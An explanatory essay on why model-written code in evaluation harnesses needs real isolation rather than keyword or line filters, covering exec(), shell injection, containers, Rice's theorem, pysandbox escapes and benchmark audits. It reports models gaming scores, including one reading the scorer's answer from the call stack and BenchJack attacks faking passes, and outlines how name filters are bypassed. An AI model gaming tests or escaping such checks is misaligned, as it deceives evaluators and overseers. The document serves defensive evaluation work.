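# Running model-written code in evaluation harnesses, and why keyword and line filters do not make it safe

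## How an evaluation harness runs code written by a model

An evaluation harness is a program that gives a language model its tasks, runs what the model produces and computes the score. For programming tasks, the harness usually executes programs that no person has read. Comparing the model's text with a reference answer would be safer, but it measures code badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. They instead ran each program against tests from HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They drew 200 samples per problem, or 32,800 programs for one model, which is too many to review by hand.

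Model-written code, meaning any program or command that a language model produces, is therefore untrusted code, whatever the model's intent. OpenAI released its *human-eval* harness with notes that strongly discourage running the program outside a robust sandbox (an environment with limits enforced from outside the program). It also disabled the line that executes the code so that users had to read the warning first.

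### One task from prompt to score

A HumanEval prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should return. The model replies with text. The harness joins that text and the test code into one string, which it then has to run.

Hugging Face's *code_eval / execute.py*, a public file adapted from OpenAI's harness, shows the usual method. The harness starts a second process, gives it a temporary folder, sets a timer, and passes the model's code and the tests as one string to exec(), a Python function that runs a string as code inside the process that calls it. The tests are statements that raise an error if an answer is wrong. If exec() finishes without an error, the next line of the harness writes "passed" to a list that both processes share. An error produces "failed", and an expired timer produces "timed out". The parent process waits up to one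 second past the limit, kills the child if it is still running, and reads the first entry in the list.

The process that runs the model's code also records the result, and a pass means only that nothing went wrong before the last line. The test runner in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) is stricter. It requires an explicit success signal after the tests complete, and it saves the result-writing function before the model's code can replace it. It correctly failed every fake its developers tried, including programs that exit cleanly and programs that forge the signal, but they state that these safeguards are not a security boundary against adversarial code.

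Newer benchmarks mostly test agents. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops. The harness then tests the files the agent left behind. Model-written code therefore runs both while the agent works and during grading.

### Three harms and four sources of bad code

The obvious harm is damage to the host, as when the code deletes files, fills the disk or leaves something running. Code can also steal secrets by reading a password or a private dataset and sending it away, without breaking anything. A third harm is a false score, which can occur even when the machine is intact and nothing has leaked.

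Chen and colleagues built their sandbox to stop programs from altering a host or network, persisting on it, reaching its sensitive resources or copying data out. Those goals cover damage and theft, but not tampering with the score. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the isolation technology works as configured, and ask whether the code can still obtain a pass that it hasn't earned. The routes they collect include reading the expected answers, forging the report of a test run, changing the tests or the tools that the tests call, and leaving files behind in one test case that alter the next. Even perfect isolation between the sandbox and the host stops none of these if the tests are inside the sandbox.

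Most harmful code that a model writes is probably harmful by accident. Generated programs are often incorrect, and a clean-up routine with the wrong path can delete the same files as a malicious program.

A model that tries to raise its score without solving the task poses a different problem. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from the evaluation organisation METR in which a model inspected Python's call stack (the record of which functions are running) and retrieved the answer the scorer had already calculated.

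The remaining sources of harmful code involve an outsider. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) warn in *SandboxEval* that a malicious developer could train a poisoned model, one that slips harmful code into its answers, and that an attacker could manipulate a model's input to get harmful output. In a harness, that input includes the task data, so an attacker might put instructions in a repository or document that the model reads for the task. Rabin and colleagues raise both as risks, whereas evaluators have observed mistakes and score-seeking.

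A crude obstacle will stop a fair number of mistakes, because they aren't deliberate attempts to get around it. But an agent trying to get a high score may well try something else when a command fails, and an outsider can take their time studying a public harness before choosing what to plant.

### What the code can reach

A process is a running program with its own memory. It runs under a user account, and when it opens a file, the operating system checks what that account may do, not who wrote the code. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for access a program has merely because of the process or user it runs as. A function that sorts a list needs no access to the network or to anyone's home directory, but if the harness has that access, the function normally gets it too.

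What the code can access through ambient authority depends on the machine. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that individual researchers run such code directly on personal laptops with few or no protections. On a laptop, that access may include years of private files.

With ordinary settings, the common ways of running the code compare like this:

| Way of running the code | Memory | Test answers | Files | Keys in environment variables | Network |
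|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exec() in the harness's own process | The harness's own | Any that the harness has loaded or can open | All that the harness's user can open | Readable | Same as the harness |
| Child process | Separate | Any in the joined test code or in readable files | All that the harness's user can open | Readable unless the harness replaces the environment | Same as the harness |
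| Shell command with shell=True | Separate | Any in readable files | All that the harness's user can open | Readable unless the harness replaces the environment | Same as the harness |
| Container | Separate | Any that the operator puts inside | The container's own, plus shared folders | Only those that the operator passes in | Usually open to the outside |

### exec() and child processes

Calling exec() directly in the harness is the simplest way to run the model's code, but it gives the least protection. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a guide for programmers of the company's small camera boards, explains that code passed to exec() can do anything the calling script can, including deleting every file on the device. The model's code also shares the harness's memory, where it may find the expected answers and the variable that holds the score. If the model's code loops forever, the harness stalls.

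Some harnesses appear to restrict exec() by giving it an empty dictionary of global names, as Hugging Face's file does. This hides the harness's own variables from an ordinary lookup by name, but the code can still use Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load further modules. According to *exec-used / W0122*, a help page for the Python code checker Pylint, all the built-ins stay available unless the dictionary has an explicit entry for them.

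A child process has its own memory, so the code can't directly overwrite the harness's variables, and the parent can kill it when time runs out. If Python creates the child by copying the parent, as it long did by default on Linux, the child still starts with a copy of everything the parent had loaded. But both processes run under the same user account, so the operating system gives them the same access to files. Hugging Face's harness also disables a list of destructive functions inside the child, a guard described in its comments as "NOT a security sandbox".

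The child process can also inherit API keys, the passwords a harness uses for paid access to a commercial model. Developers often keep these keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes on to the processes it starts. Python's *subprocess* module, the standard tool for starting other programs, passes on the whole environment by default, according to its documentation. Pydantic, which publishes a library for building agents, warns its users that a command the model writes can therefore read the keys. A harness can supply a fresh environment instead, but the child process can still read a key stored in a file it has access to.

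### What shell=True does

A harness that runs commands rather than Python strings can do so with or without a shell. Python's subprocess module does not use a shell by default. The caller supplies a list whose first item names a program, and the program receives each later item as a single argument, with any spaces or punctuation intact.

With shell=True, the caller normally supplies one string. On Linux and macOS, Python starts the system shell, /bin/sh, and passes it the string as a command. The shell processes the string as though someone had typed it at a prompt. It splits the string into words, fills in variables, expands file-name wildcards and connects programs with pipes. Certain characters mark the end of one command and the start of another. The shell then starts the programs named in the commands.

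The fault called shell injection comes from that reading. An older edition of the Python documentation illustrates it with a script that asks for a file name, adds the reply to a command that displays files, and passes the result to the shell. The user enters a name, a separator, and a command to delete everything on the disk. The script's author intended the whole reply to be a file name, but the shell ends the first command at the separator and runs the deletion as a second command.

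Pasting a model's reply into a shell command string is a mistake, even when the model has no hostile intent. If a harness puts the model's program between single quotes in a command that tells Python to run it, an apostrophe in a comment can end the quotation early. The shell then tries to interpret the rest of the program as commands. Python's developers once "strongly discouraged" using shell=True with strings built from outside input. They now say the application is responsible for quoting every space and special character correctly.

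An argument list prevents shell injection because no shell reads the text, although Windows may open batch files in a shell whatever the caller does. The list doesn't limit a program that the harness runs on purpose. If it names the Python interpreter and a file that the model wrote, Python will run that file with all the user's permissions. Shell injection happens when data is treated as commands, but a harness is supposed to run the model's output, so fixing the quoting doesn't restrict what the model's code can do.

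This is even clearer with agents, because the shell is often the tool being tested. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, documents a current component that runs the model's commands directly on the host with `shell=True` and no sandboxing. The component can limit its file operations to one directory, but LangChain notes that shell commands can still reach any path. The example code in *Local shell*, OpenAI's guide to running commands that a model requests, leaves out security checks for brevity, and OpenAI tells developers not to run untrusted commands in production without adding safeguards.

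### Containers and the kernel they share

Docker's *Running containers* defines a container as a process that runs on a host with its own file system, networking and isolated process tree. Processes in a container send their requests to the same kernel as every other process on the machine, so a container is not a separate computer. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles files, memory and network traffic.

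The isolation comes from features of that kernel. Namespaces keep a process from seeing processes in other containers or on the host. Control groups limit its use of memory, processor time and disk traffic, which helps against a runaway program but does not protect data. Linux also divides the powers of the administrator account, root, into separate "capabilities", and Docker withholds most of these by default, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. According to Docker, the main remaining risk is that the default capabilities and shared folders may provide incomplete isolation, either alone or combined with a kernel flaw. In 2021, Chen and colleagues judged ordinary containers too weak for HumanEval and added a layer that emulates the host's resources.

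Still, a container with default settings isolates code much better than a child process does. Much of the trouble starts when operators remove that isolation. A privileged container runs with most of the kernel's usual protections switched off. Docker's --privileged setting turns on every capability, disables the default security profiles and grants access to all of the host's devices. Docker calls the result "not a securely sandboxed process" and warns that it can take control of the host. The setting exists for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker, which may be useful for a benchmark whose tasks involve containers.

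Sharing Docker's control socket with a container has a similar effect, though the risk is less obvious. Programs use the socket to send commands to the Docker service, which normally runs as root on the host. Code with access to the socket can start a new container with any of the host's folders attached. A more ordinary leak occurs when an operator passes an API key into the container as an environment variable, where the model's code can read it.

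A container has its own network connection, but code inside it can usually still reach the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs, left the network open for 642 runs of Claude Opus 5. In 32 of them the agent contacted code-hosting sites, and in 25 it downloaded the task's own repository, which might have contained the finished repair. The container protected the host, but the scores from those runs are hard to trust.

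Harnesses also differ in where they run the tests and when they introduce the grading files. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, runs its tests in the container where the agent has just worked. The harness for SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software repairs, moves the agent's changes to a fresh container, but it reads the verdict from a log that the changed code can also print to. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) introduces the grading files only after the agent has finished. This keeps the agent from reading them early, but it wouldn't by itself undo a change to the tools that the tests rely on.

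In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents build biological AI tools. The harness kills the agent's remaining processes and scores the submitted tool in a separate environment with no network. The submitted code runs there under an unprivileged account that can't read the answers. Before calculating the final score, the harness kills any processes that code has left running.

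## Why the text of a program does not settle what it will do

A harness can't make model-written code safe by searching the model's answer for forbidden words and refusing to run anything that contains one. This check takes much less work than isolating the program, and if it were reliable, the choice between a child process and a container would matter much less.

A filter here is a function that takes the text of a program and returns either "run" or "refuse". It has to return an answer for every text, because the harness needs one to proceed. (Some filters delete the offending lines and run what remains, which amounts to refusing one program and running another.) Safety depends on what the program does when it runs, such as whether it ever deletes a file outside its own temporary folder. If two programs do the same thing, either both are safe or neither is, even if their text differs.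 So the question is how well a filter can determine from a program's text whether it will behave safely.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, and it is a property of behaviour if it depends only on what the program computes, however the program is written. Any text editor can check whether a program contains the word "import", because that depends only on the text. But if requests to the operating system count as part of what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file outside its folder.

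The proof relies on an older result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a program that takes another program's text, uses the algorithm to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input, then loops forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, this new program would finish exactly when it doesn't finish, which is a contradiction.

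Now suppose that somebody has a perfect filter, one that refuses every harmful program and runs every harmless one. Take any program *a* that only calculates and touches no files, and any input *i*. Write a new program *t* with two steps:

1. Run *a* on *i*.
2. Delete the user's files.

*t* reaches the deletion, and is therefore harmful, if and only if *a* finishes on *i*. Given the text of *t*, a perfect filter would answer "refuse" if *a* finishes on *i* and "run" if it doesn't, without anyone having to run *t*. Such a filter would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same argument works if *t* ends by sending away an API key or overwriting a score.

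A filter that always answers must therefore run some harmful programs or refuse some harmless ones, but it need not do both. A filter that refuses everything never runs a harmful program. A less extreme filter could accept only programs made of numbers, brackets and the four signs of arithmetic. Every program it accepts is safe, and all its mistakes are refusals. So an allowlist can be completely safe despite the theorem if it is strict enough, but it will refuse some harmless programs.

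Some compilers reject any program that might treat a piece of text as a number, including some that never would. They can do this because the language makes programmers write in a form that a machine can check. Another approach is to attach a proof of safety to each program, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. But a harness usually exists to test ordinary Python as a model writes it, so it can rarely require a special language.

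Because a harness stops each program at a time limit, the question is only whether the program does harm before then, say within its first billion steps. An algorithm can decide this by running the program for that many steps and watching what it does. The program has to run somewhere that a deletion does no damage, so a harness that can perform this check already has a sandbox and doesn't need the filter.

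Rice's theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter will be wrong. It would hold even if a filter failed only on contrived programs that no model would ever write. How often filters fail in practice depends on the language, and Python and shell code are unusually hard to filter.

### Names and objects in Python

A filter that searches a Python program for forbidden names, such as the name of the function that opens files, can miss names that the program builds while it runs. A program can join two strings (pieces of text stored as data), reverse one, or work one out letter by letter. It can then pass the result to a standard Python function that returns whatever has that name. The forbidden name appears only in the computer's memory, after the filter has finished. Even a string written out in full can hide a name from the filter, because any character in it can be written as a numeric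 code, as the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter explains.

A rule against the import statement, which loads a module (a file of ready-made code), has the same weakness. The statement is the most common way to load a module, "but it is not the only way", according to the Python documentation's chapter *The import system*. Some functions also load a module, given its name as a string. A denylist can include those functions, but the program can then look them up by computed names too.

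The links between Python objects are a bigger problem for filters than spelling. Every value in Python is an object. Most objects link to their class, and each class lists the classes it builds on, as Safari Books Online's *Built-in Attributes* explains. These links are attributes, which are named items that belong to an object. Python's special attributes "provide access to the implementation", according to the Python documentation, and debuggers and testing tools depend on them. Code can also use them to start from a harmless value and follow links to parts of the interpreter that the filter was meant to block.

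The dangerous module is often already in memory, because Python caches the modules a process imports. If the model's code runs inside the harness's own process, that cache holds whatever the harness imported, which usually includes modules for handling files and starting other programs. The model's code can use these modules without importing anything if it can find a reference to them.

A permitted library may well give code access to a forbidden module. When one module imports another in the usual way, it stores the imported module under a name that any code with access to the importing module can normally read. Suppose a harness permits a statistics library that imports the operating-system module. The harness has then permitted both, although its allowlist names only the library. An allowlist of module names is therefore much less restrictive than it looks, unless someone has checked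 what each permitted module refers to and what its functions can do.

The failure of pysandbox gives some idea of how hard that checking is. Pysandbox was an in-process guard for Python, meaning code that disables dangerous functions inside the same process that then runs the untrusted program. It had an advantage over a text filter because it could intervene in the running interpreter. Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails*, while the project was still going well, that it used an allowlist for Python's built-in functions and a denylist for the attributes of objects. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) told Python's core developers why three years of work on it had failed.

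The first escape came three months after the first release, when someone found a way to alter the dictionary (Python's table of names and values) that holds the built-in functions. Stinner blocked the common operations for removing entries from a dictionary. Someone then altered the same dictionary another way, and Stinner blocked that too. People found more holes seven months later.

In 2013 a security challenge produced two further escapes in less than a day. In one, the untrusted code used the record of an error to reach the record of running functions, and from there the trusted program's variables. The model in METR's case took much the same route to the scorer's answer. The other escape used a permitted function that compiles code. That function has no obvious connection with files, but untrusted code could make its error messages display lines from any file on the disk.

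Stinner took the compiling function as proof that the design could not work. Blocking the function that opens files achieves little if unrelated functions give access to files indirectly. Just two directories of Python 3.4's core held more than 126,000 lines of C code, and a single bug anywhere in the core could be enough for an escape. Stinner concluded that the whole Python process has to run inside an external sandbox.

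This is a developer's testimony, not a controlled test, but the escapes were real and Stinner was arguing against three years of their own work. Others had reached the same view earlier. Fijalkowski (2016), in *Challenge*, recalled trying to convince Stinner at the start that the approach was "entirely unworkable". Fedora's guide to secure coding, *The Python Programming Language*, states that sandboxing untrusted Python code "does not work reliably".

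*The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013) quotes a dissenting message from Glenn Linderman, who suspected that some of pysandbox's more onerous restrictions came from the way Python is implemented and not from the language itself. He suggested that a restricted subset of Python, with a compiler that enforced the restrictions, "might still be a useful language". This is the allowlist idea again, and it is consistent with Rice's theorem. Such restricted interpreters exist, but they run only part of Python.

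### Lines, statements and syntax trees

A line filter deletes or rejects individual lines based on their text, for example every line that begins with "import". It has all the weaknesses described so far, and others because a line in a file is not always one Python statement. The Python documentation distinguishes physical lines, which end at a line break in the file, from logical lines, which Python parses. An open bracket, or a backslash at the end of a physical line, continues the statement on the next line. A semicolon lets several statements share a line. Code inside a function is usually indented, so a filter that checks how lines begin must also account for indentation.

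A filter that deletes every line beginning with "import" will miss some imports and damage some harmless programs. It misses an import that comes after another statement on the same line. A program that calculates customs charges may contain several lines of explanatory text, one of which begins with "import duties", and the filter deletes that line even though it isn't code. If a real import statement runs over four lines, the filter may delete only the first, which leaves three lines that Python can't interpret, and the whole program fails. These mistakes can happen without a hostile author, since programmers routinely split long import statements over several lines.

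Even the characters in the file may differ from the characters Python ends up with. Python converts names to a standard form as it reads them, treating certain unusual versions of a letter as the ordinary letter, so a search of the raw text for a function's name can miss it. Keywords such as "import" are an exception and must be spelled exactly. A program saved as a file can also declare its own character encoding near the top, so a filter that assumes the usual encoding may check different text from what Python runs.

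A syntax-tree filter avoids nearly all of this. It uses Python's own parser to turn the text into a tree of statements and expressions, and then checks the tree. An import statement appears as one in the tree however it was laid out on the page. The parser also drops comments, marks strings as strings, and puts names in their standard form. A filter of this kind can refuse every import statement, as long as it and the harness use the same version of Python.

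When a program reads an attribute of a variable, the syntax tree records the names of the variable and the attribute. It can't in general record which object the variable will hold, since that may depend on the input, a file, or what an earlier loop did. So the reachable objects are as much of a problem as before. The filter can refuse attributes with suspicious names, but a permitted function may be able to look up the same attributes using a computed string.

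In 2016, a developer invited others to break a sandbox that analysed the code's syntax tree and replaced Python's function for looking up attributes. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, reported that a standard library helper still used the original lookup function, so untrusted code could use the helper to read the secret attribute. Stinner added that analysing the tree was also "not enough". Python commonly stores an object's attributes in a dictionary, and code that obtains that dictionary can probably read them without an attribute lookup.

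A syntax-tree filter could reject any program that looks up an attribute or calls a function outside a short list of harmless ones. That might well be safe, but it would also reject a large share of ordinary programs, because in Python even appending to a list normally takes an attribute lookup.

### Commands that the shell rewrites

A filter on an agent's commands reads each command before the shell fills in variables, expands wildcards, removes quotation marks, and runs any command whose output becomes part of another command. The name of the program that finally runs may therefore not appear in the text the filter checked. A character can also have a special meaning in only one shell, as MITRE's *CWE-184* points out (MITRE is an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses). A list of dangerous characters written for one shell may therefore be incomplete for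 another.

In principle, a filter could imitate how the shell rewrites a command and check the result, but it would need the same variables and files that the shell will have when the command runs. Even if the filter did this perfectly, many different programs can have the same effect, and it would have to recognize all of them.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, treat a denylist rule as a function *r*(*c*, *a*) of a command *c* and its arguments *a* that returns true or false. The list blocks a command if any rule returns true. An operation is a change in the state of the machine, *o*: *S* → *S*, such as the contents of a certain file appearing in the output. A list blocks an operation *incompletely* if it stops at least one command that performs the operation but allows at least one other that also performs it. The rules check *c* and *a*, but the person who wrote them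 cares about *o*, so the protection extends only as far as that person's knowledge of the available commands.

One of Chen and Lin's examples is a list of six rules from a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rules are meant to stop an agent from printing files of environment variables, which often hold API keys. Each rule names a familiar program for viewing or searching text, but programs for copying or comparing files can also print these files in normal use. Chen and Lin found similar gaps in most of the lists they tested, and their statistics support two explanations: the people who write the lists don't know the less common commands, and they deliberately leave out general-purpose commands because agents need them for legitimate work. A longer list helps with the first problem, but it can't block a command that the agent has to be able to use.

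Agents make filtering harder because they work in steps. Almost any operator would let an agent run a project's tests, and the command looks the same every time. But its effect depends on the test files, which the agent may have edited two commands earlier. To judge the command, the filter would have to read every file the command will execute, and it would still have to determine what a Python program will do.

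### Correct answers that a filter fails

Refusing a harmless program does no damage to a machine, but it can ruin a measurement. The following figures are invented to show how.

A model gives one solution to each of 100 problems, and 80 of the solutions are correct. Of those 80, 24 need the line "import math", because they use a square root or a logarithm. As a precaution, the harness deletes every line that begins with "import" and runs the rest. All 24 then stop with an error when they first try to use the missing module. The harness counts

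80 − 24 = 56

and reports a score of 56% for a model that solved 80% of the problems. It has thrown away 30% of the correct solutions (24 out of 80), and none of those was dangerous. The result gives no hint of this, because a program that crashes for want of a module goes down as "failed", just like a program with a wrong answer.

The loss might be tolerable if it were the same for every model, but the filter can lower some scores more than others and so change the ranking. Suppose another model solves only 70 of the problems but usually writes square roots with Python's power operator, so only 6 of its correct solutions import the module. It scores 64 and ranks above the better model because of a difference in coding style.

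An operator who notices the problem can load the mathematics module in advance. But other solutions will need the module for dates or for text patterns, so the operator ends up building an allowlist of modules, which also lets in everything those modules refer to. It would also help to refuse whole programs instead of deleting lines from them, and to count the refusals separately. In the first model's case, if none of the wrong solutions imported anything, the report would list 56 passed, 20 failed and 24 refused, and readers could see that the filter was affecting the score.

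Pysandbox had the same problem on a larger scale. Each escape led to another prohibition, and each release made it harder to write ordinary Python inside the sandbox. Pysandbox even forbade deleting an entry from a dictionary. Stinner judged that it could not be used in practice for anything more complex than "1+(2*3)". These restrictions still did not make it safe. Chen and Lin assume that people who write command denylists face a similar pressure and keep their lists short because more general ones would block too much normal development work.

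### Permission as the default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed this choice in their 1975 survey of how computers protect information. One of their eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system should deny access unless stated conditions are met, whereas a denylist allows everything it does not specifically refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of its objects, so refusing access by default keeps those objects inaccessible.

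Their other argument is that errors are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that excludes. The first tends to fail by refusing something it should have allowed, and a user soon complains, whereas the second tends to fail by allowing something it should have refused, which nobody notices in normal use. The invented example shows that this argument can fail in a harness. A refusal recorded as a wrong answer is nearly as hard to notice as an escape, because no user is there to complain. So an allowlist in a harness has the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder described only if the harness reports its refusals as refusals.

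They also asked for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. A text filter checks the program once, before it runs, and does not check the accesses the program makes while running.

Wrongly denying access in a benchmark usually produces a wrong score, which the operator can correct later. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access may not be the safe default for systems such as cars and planes, which is a serious concern for a control system in flight.

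MITRE has a weakness class, CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", for products whose protection relies on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. The entry dates from 2006 and includes examples from many kinds of software. One filter blocked web addresses that began with "http" or "https" but not "ftp". Another product stopped users from automatically opening one risky type of file but accepted a different type that could do the same harm. More recently, an interface for generating text with language models left the Windows folder separator off its list, which let attackers delete files. A 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing assigns CWE-184 to a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models, which ran Python scripts that a model had written.

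Cleaning up input instead of rejecting it can make things worse. In one of MITRE's examples, a programmer replaces dangerous characters in a user's name with codes meant to be harmless, then passes the name to the shell. Each code ends in a semicolon, which the shell treats as the end of a command, so the replacement adds a character that an attacker needs to inject a command.

MITRE advises developers not to rely exclusively on detecting bad input, because there are too many ways to encode a character and a list will probably miss some. It says they should use such detection only to notice suspicious activity, and use mechanisms that identify good input for protection. A harness developer could reasonably follow that advice by using the word list to flag programs for a person to review. MITRE also warns that a denylist may stop well-known attacks but miss small variations on them, so a developer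 who tests a filter only against well-known attacks learns little about whether it will stop others.

In *Creating a reliable sandboxed Python environment*, davidfstr (2015) wanted to run programs that strangers submitted to a web service. The plan was to allow only calculation, standard input and output, and reading files in certain folders. This allowlist of powers closely follows Saltzer and Schroeder, but the only way to enforce it inside Python seemed to be to replace the standard modules that grant other powers, which davidfstr recognised as "just a blacklist" again. The replies pointed to the operating system, which receives a program's request to open a file however the program's code is written. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, has a sandbox that works at a similar level. Untrusted code may calculate whatever it likes, and a separate process decides on each request for input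 or output.

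## What audits of harness code have found

Most benchmark developers publish their harness code, so anyone can check whether evaluations rely on lists of forbidden names. Some do, and have since at least 2021, when OpenAI released HumanEval with a file that uses such a list.

### The guard in HumanEval's harness

OpenAI's file, *execution.py*, follows the same procedure as Hugging Face's later version. Once the child process has its temporary folder, the harness saves three functions it needs for cleanup, then calls reliability_guard, which disables other functions. It then starts the timer, three seconds by default, and runs the answer and its tests with exec(). It discards anything the program prints and raises an error if the program tries to read keyboard input. Afterwards it restores the saved functions.

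The guard replaces 26 functions in Python's operating-system module with None, Python's value for "nothing", so a program that calls one gets an error. These include functions that delete or rename files, change permissions, kill processes and start new ones. The guard also disables a few functions elsewhere, including the standard tool for launching other programs, and stops five modules from loading. It can also cap memory, but only if the caller sets a limit, and the harness doesn't set one.

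This denylist has large gaps. It leaves out the built-in function that opens files, and it has no entry for network connections. A program can still destroy an existing file's contents by opening it for writing, or read a password and send it over the network.

OpenAI didn't present the guard as protection against hostile code. Besides warning about sandboxes, it wrote in a comment above the disabled exec() line that a model was "highly unlikely" to do something "overtly malicious in response to this test suite", but that the code might act destructively because the model lacked ability or alignment. That was reasonable for a 2021 model writing one short function. It is much less reassuring for an agent that works for hours and sees the result of every command, and it doesn't address tampering with the score.

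The best argument for such a guard is that it stops accidents with almost no overhead. OpenAI's repository includes six sample answers to a toy problem, which is to write a function that returns 1. One answer tries to delete a folder by launching a system command, which the guard blocks. Another waits for ten seconds until the timer stops it, and a third tries to read keyboard input, which raises an error. The other three pass, giving the score of 0.5 that OpenAI tells users to expect.

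The guard is also fast. In OpenAI's sample output, the harness tests 32,800 programs in about 16 minutes. Suppose that starting a separate container added half a second to each program, with four running at a time, which is the harness's default. The extra time would be

32,800 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 4,100 seconds,

or 68 minutes. But an operator could put the whole batch in one container and avoid most of that delay. The guard would then keep one faulty program from spoiling the run for the others, while the container protected the machine. This seems to be the guard's proper use, and OpenAI's warnings are consistent with it.

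Without a sandbox, the guard is weak against code that tries to bypass it, because the guard only changes what certain names refer to. The original functions are still in memory, and the model's code runs in the same process with the same permissions as the guard. OpenAI's file relies on this when it saves three functions and later restores them. The model's code can restore any function it can find a reference to, and the pysandbox project showed how hard it is to remove every reference.

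The timer has the same problem, since code in the process can cancel it. The child can't switch off the parent's time limit, but when the parent kills the child, any other process the child started keeps running.

### Copies of the file

Other developers have copied the file, some without its precautions. *Reflexion*, Shinn's 2023 project on agents that learn from their own failed attempts, included OpenAI's harness with the exec() line still disabled. Shinn asked users not to run the agent in an insecure environment, because nothing validates the generated code before it runs.

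In Hugging Face's version, the exec() line is active and OpenAI's comment about malicious output is gone. The list of disabled functions is unchanged, including a duplicate entry that OpenAI apparently added by mistake. Hugging Face still offers this version as a metric that other evaluations can load. Another copy of the guard, with the same warning, is in *effibench-leaderboard / execution.py*, part of a public ranking of models by the efficiency of the code they write.

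These files show that the guard is still in circulation, but not how many people rely on it alone. An operator may run any of them inside a well-configured sandbox, and a reader couldn't tell from the file.

### A filter from 2026

Developers are also still writing new filters. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent, Claude Code, writes and revises harnesses automatically. In the paper, a harness is any code around a model that builds its prompts, directs its calls and interprets its replies. The system evaluates about 100 harnesses in each subject area, so it runs a lot of Python that no person has checked.

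A syntax-tree filter called AST-Guard examines each program first. It rejects imports of modules that handle files, processes or the network, along with 13 named functions and eight attribute names. The forbidden functions include exec(), open() and getattr(), which can look up an attribute from a computed name. AST-Guard therefore blocks several things that HumanEval's guard allows, and a program's layout can't fool it the way it can fool a line filter. For riskier subjects, such as programming and database queries, Mukherjee and Tanjim add a short allowlist of imports.

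AST-Guard still depends on names, so it has the weaknesses of any name ban. For mathematics, it also has to permit eval(), which evaluates a string as a Python expression, because the programs need to interpret formulas. AST-Guard can't check a string that a program builds while running.

AST-Guard handles refusals well. It logs each rejected program as a rejection and continues, so a refusal isn't counted as a wrong answer.

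Code that passes the filter runs under limits. Each call can take up to 30 seconds and the whole run up to 300 seconds, with at most 200 calls to a model and 100,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text). The program starts in the computer's temporary folder, and its only environment variable is PATH, which tells the system where to find programs.

The limits on time and calls are useful because they restrict how much a runaway program can use, however its code is written. Emptying the environment also keeps the program from inheriting API keys. But starting a program in a temporary folder doesn't confine it there, and none of the listed limits blocks network access or runs the program under a less privileged account. Mukherjee and Tanjim call this layer a sandbox, but file access still depends mainly on the list of names.

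The reported safety score of 0.781 was the highest of the eleven systems compared. The score measures how well the finished harnesses get models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it isn't evidence that AST-Guard stops dangerous code.

### BenchJack and its ten benchmarks

Reading one file at a time shows that a weakness exists, but not whether it is serious enough to produce false scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attacking the benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark is scored, searches for flaws, then writes an attack that aims for the highest score without doing the tasks.

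The rules kept the attacks fairly realistic. Each attack had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use an ordinary agent setup. It couldn't alter the benchmark before the evaluation began, and it could use only information and actions available to a model during a run. The attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which contains different kinds of task, the attack worked on only one kind.

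BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Four concern how the harness treats untrusted code:

- A *shared environment* means that the agent and the scorer use the same files, container or process, so that something the agent changes can alter the scoring. It is a main flaw in four benchmarks.
- *Code execution in the evaluator* means that the scorer runs text from the agent as code. This is the main flaw in two.
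- *Trusting untrusted output* means that the scorer believes a log or results file that the agent's code could have written. It is a main flaw in four.
- *Excessive permissions* are powers that the task doesn't need, such as root access or an open network. They are not the main flaw in any of the ten.

The remaining classes are answers the agent can find, model judges that follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading, loose text matching, and gaps in the scoring logic.

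The last item in the list, container settings looser than necessary, affected seven of the ten benchmarks. It looks harmless only because Wang and colleagues counted the flaws that directly produced false scores, but it can put the host at risk. AgentBench's scorer passed certain answers to eval(), which Wang and colleagues used only to falsify the score. The container that ran the scorer also had root access and a connection to Docker's control socket, so code in an answer could have taken over the host.

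The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the scores. An AI system found and classified the flaws, and the classes overlap. For example, Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, to illustrate a shared environment, but elsewhere list its main flaw as trusted output. A successful attack is much easier to check, because the official harness either reports a false pass or it doesn't. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the damage they do. Shared-environment flaws were relatively few, but one of them could usually compromise every task in a benchmark, while many of the other flaws affected a single task.

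### A line filter in use

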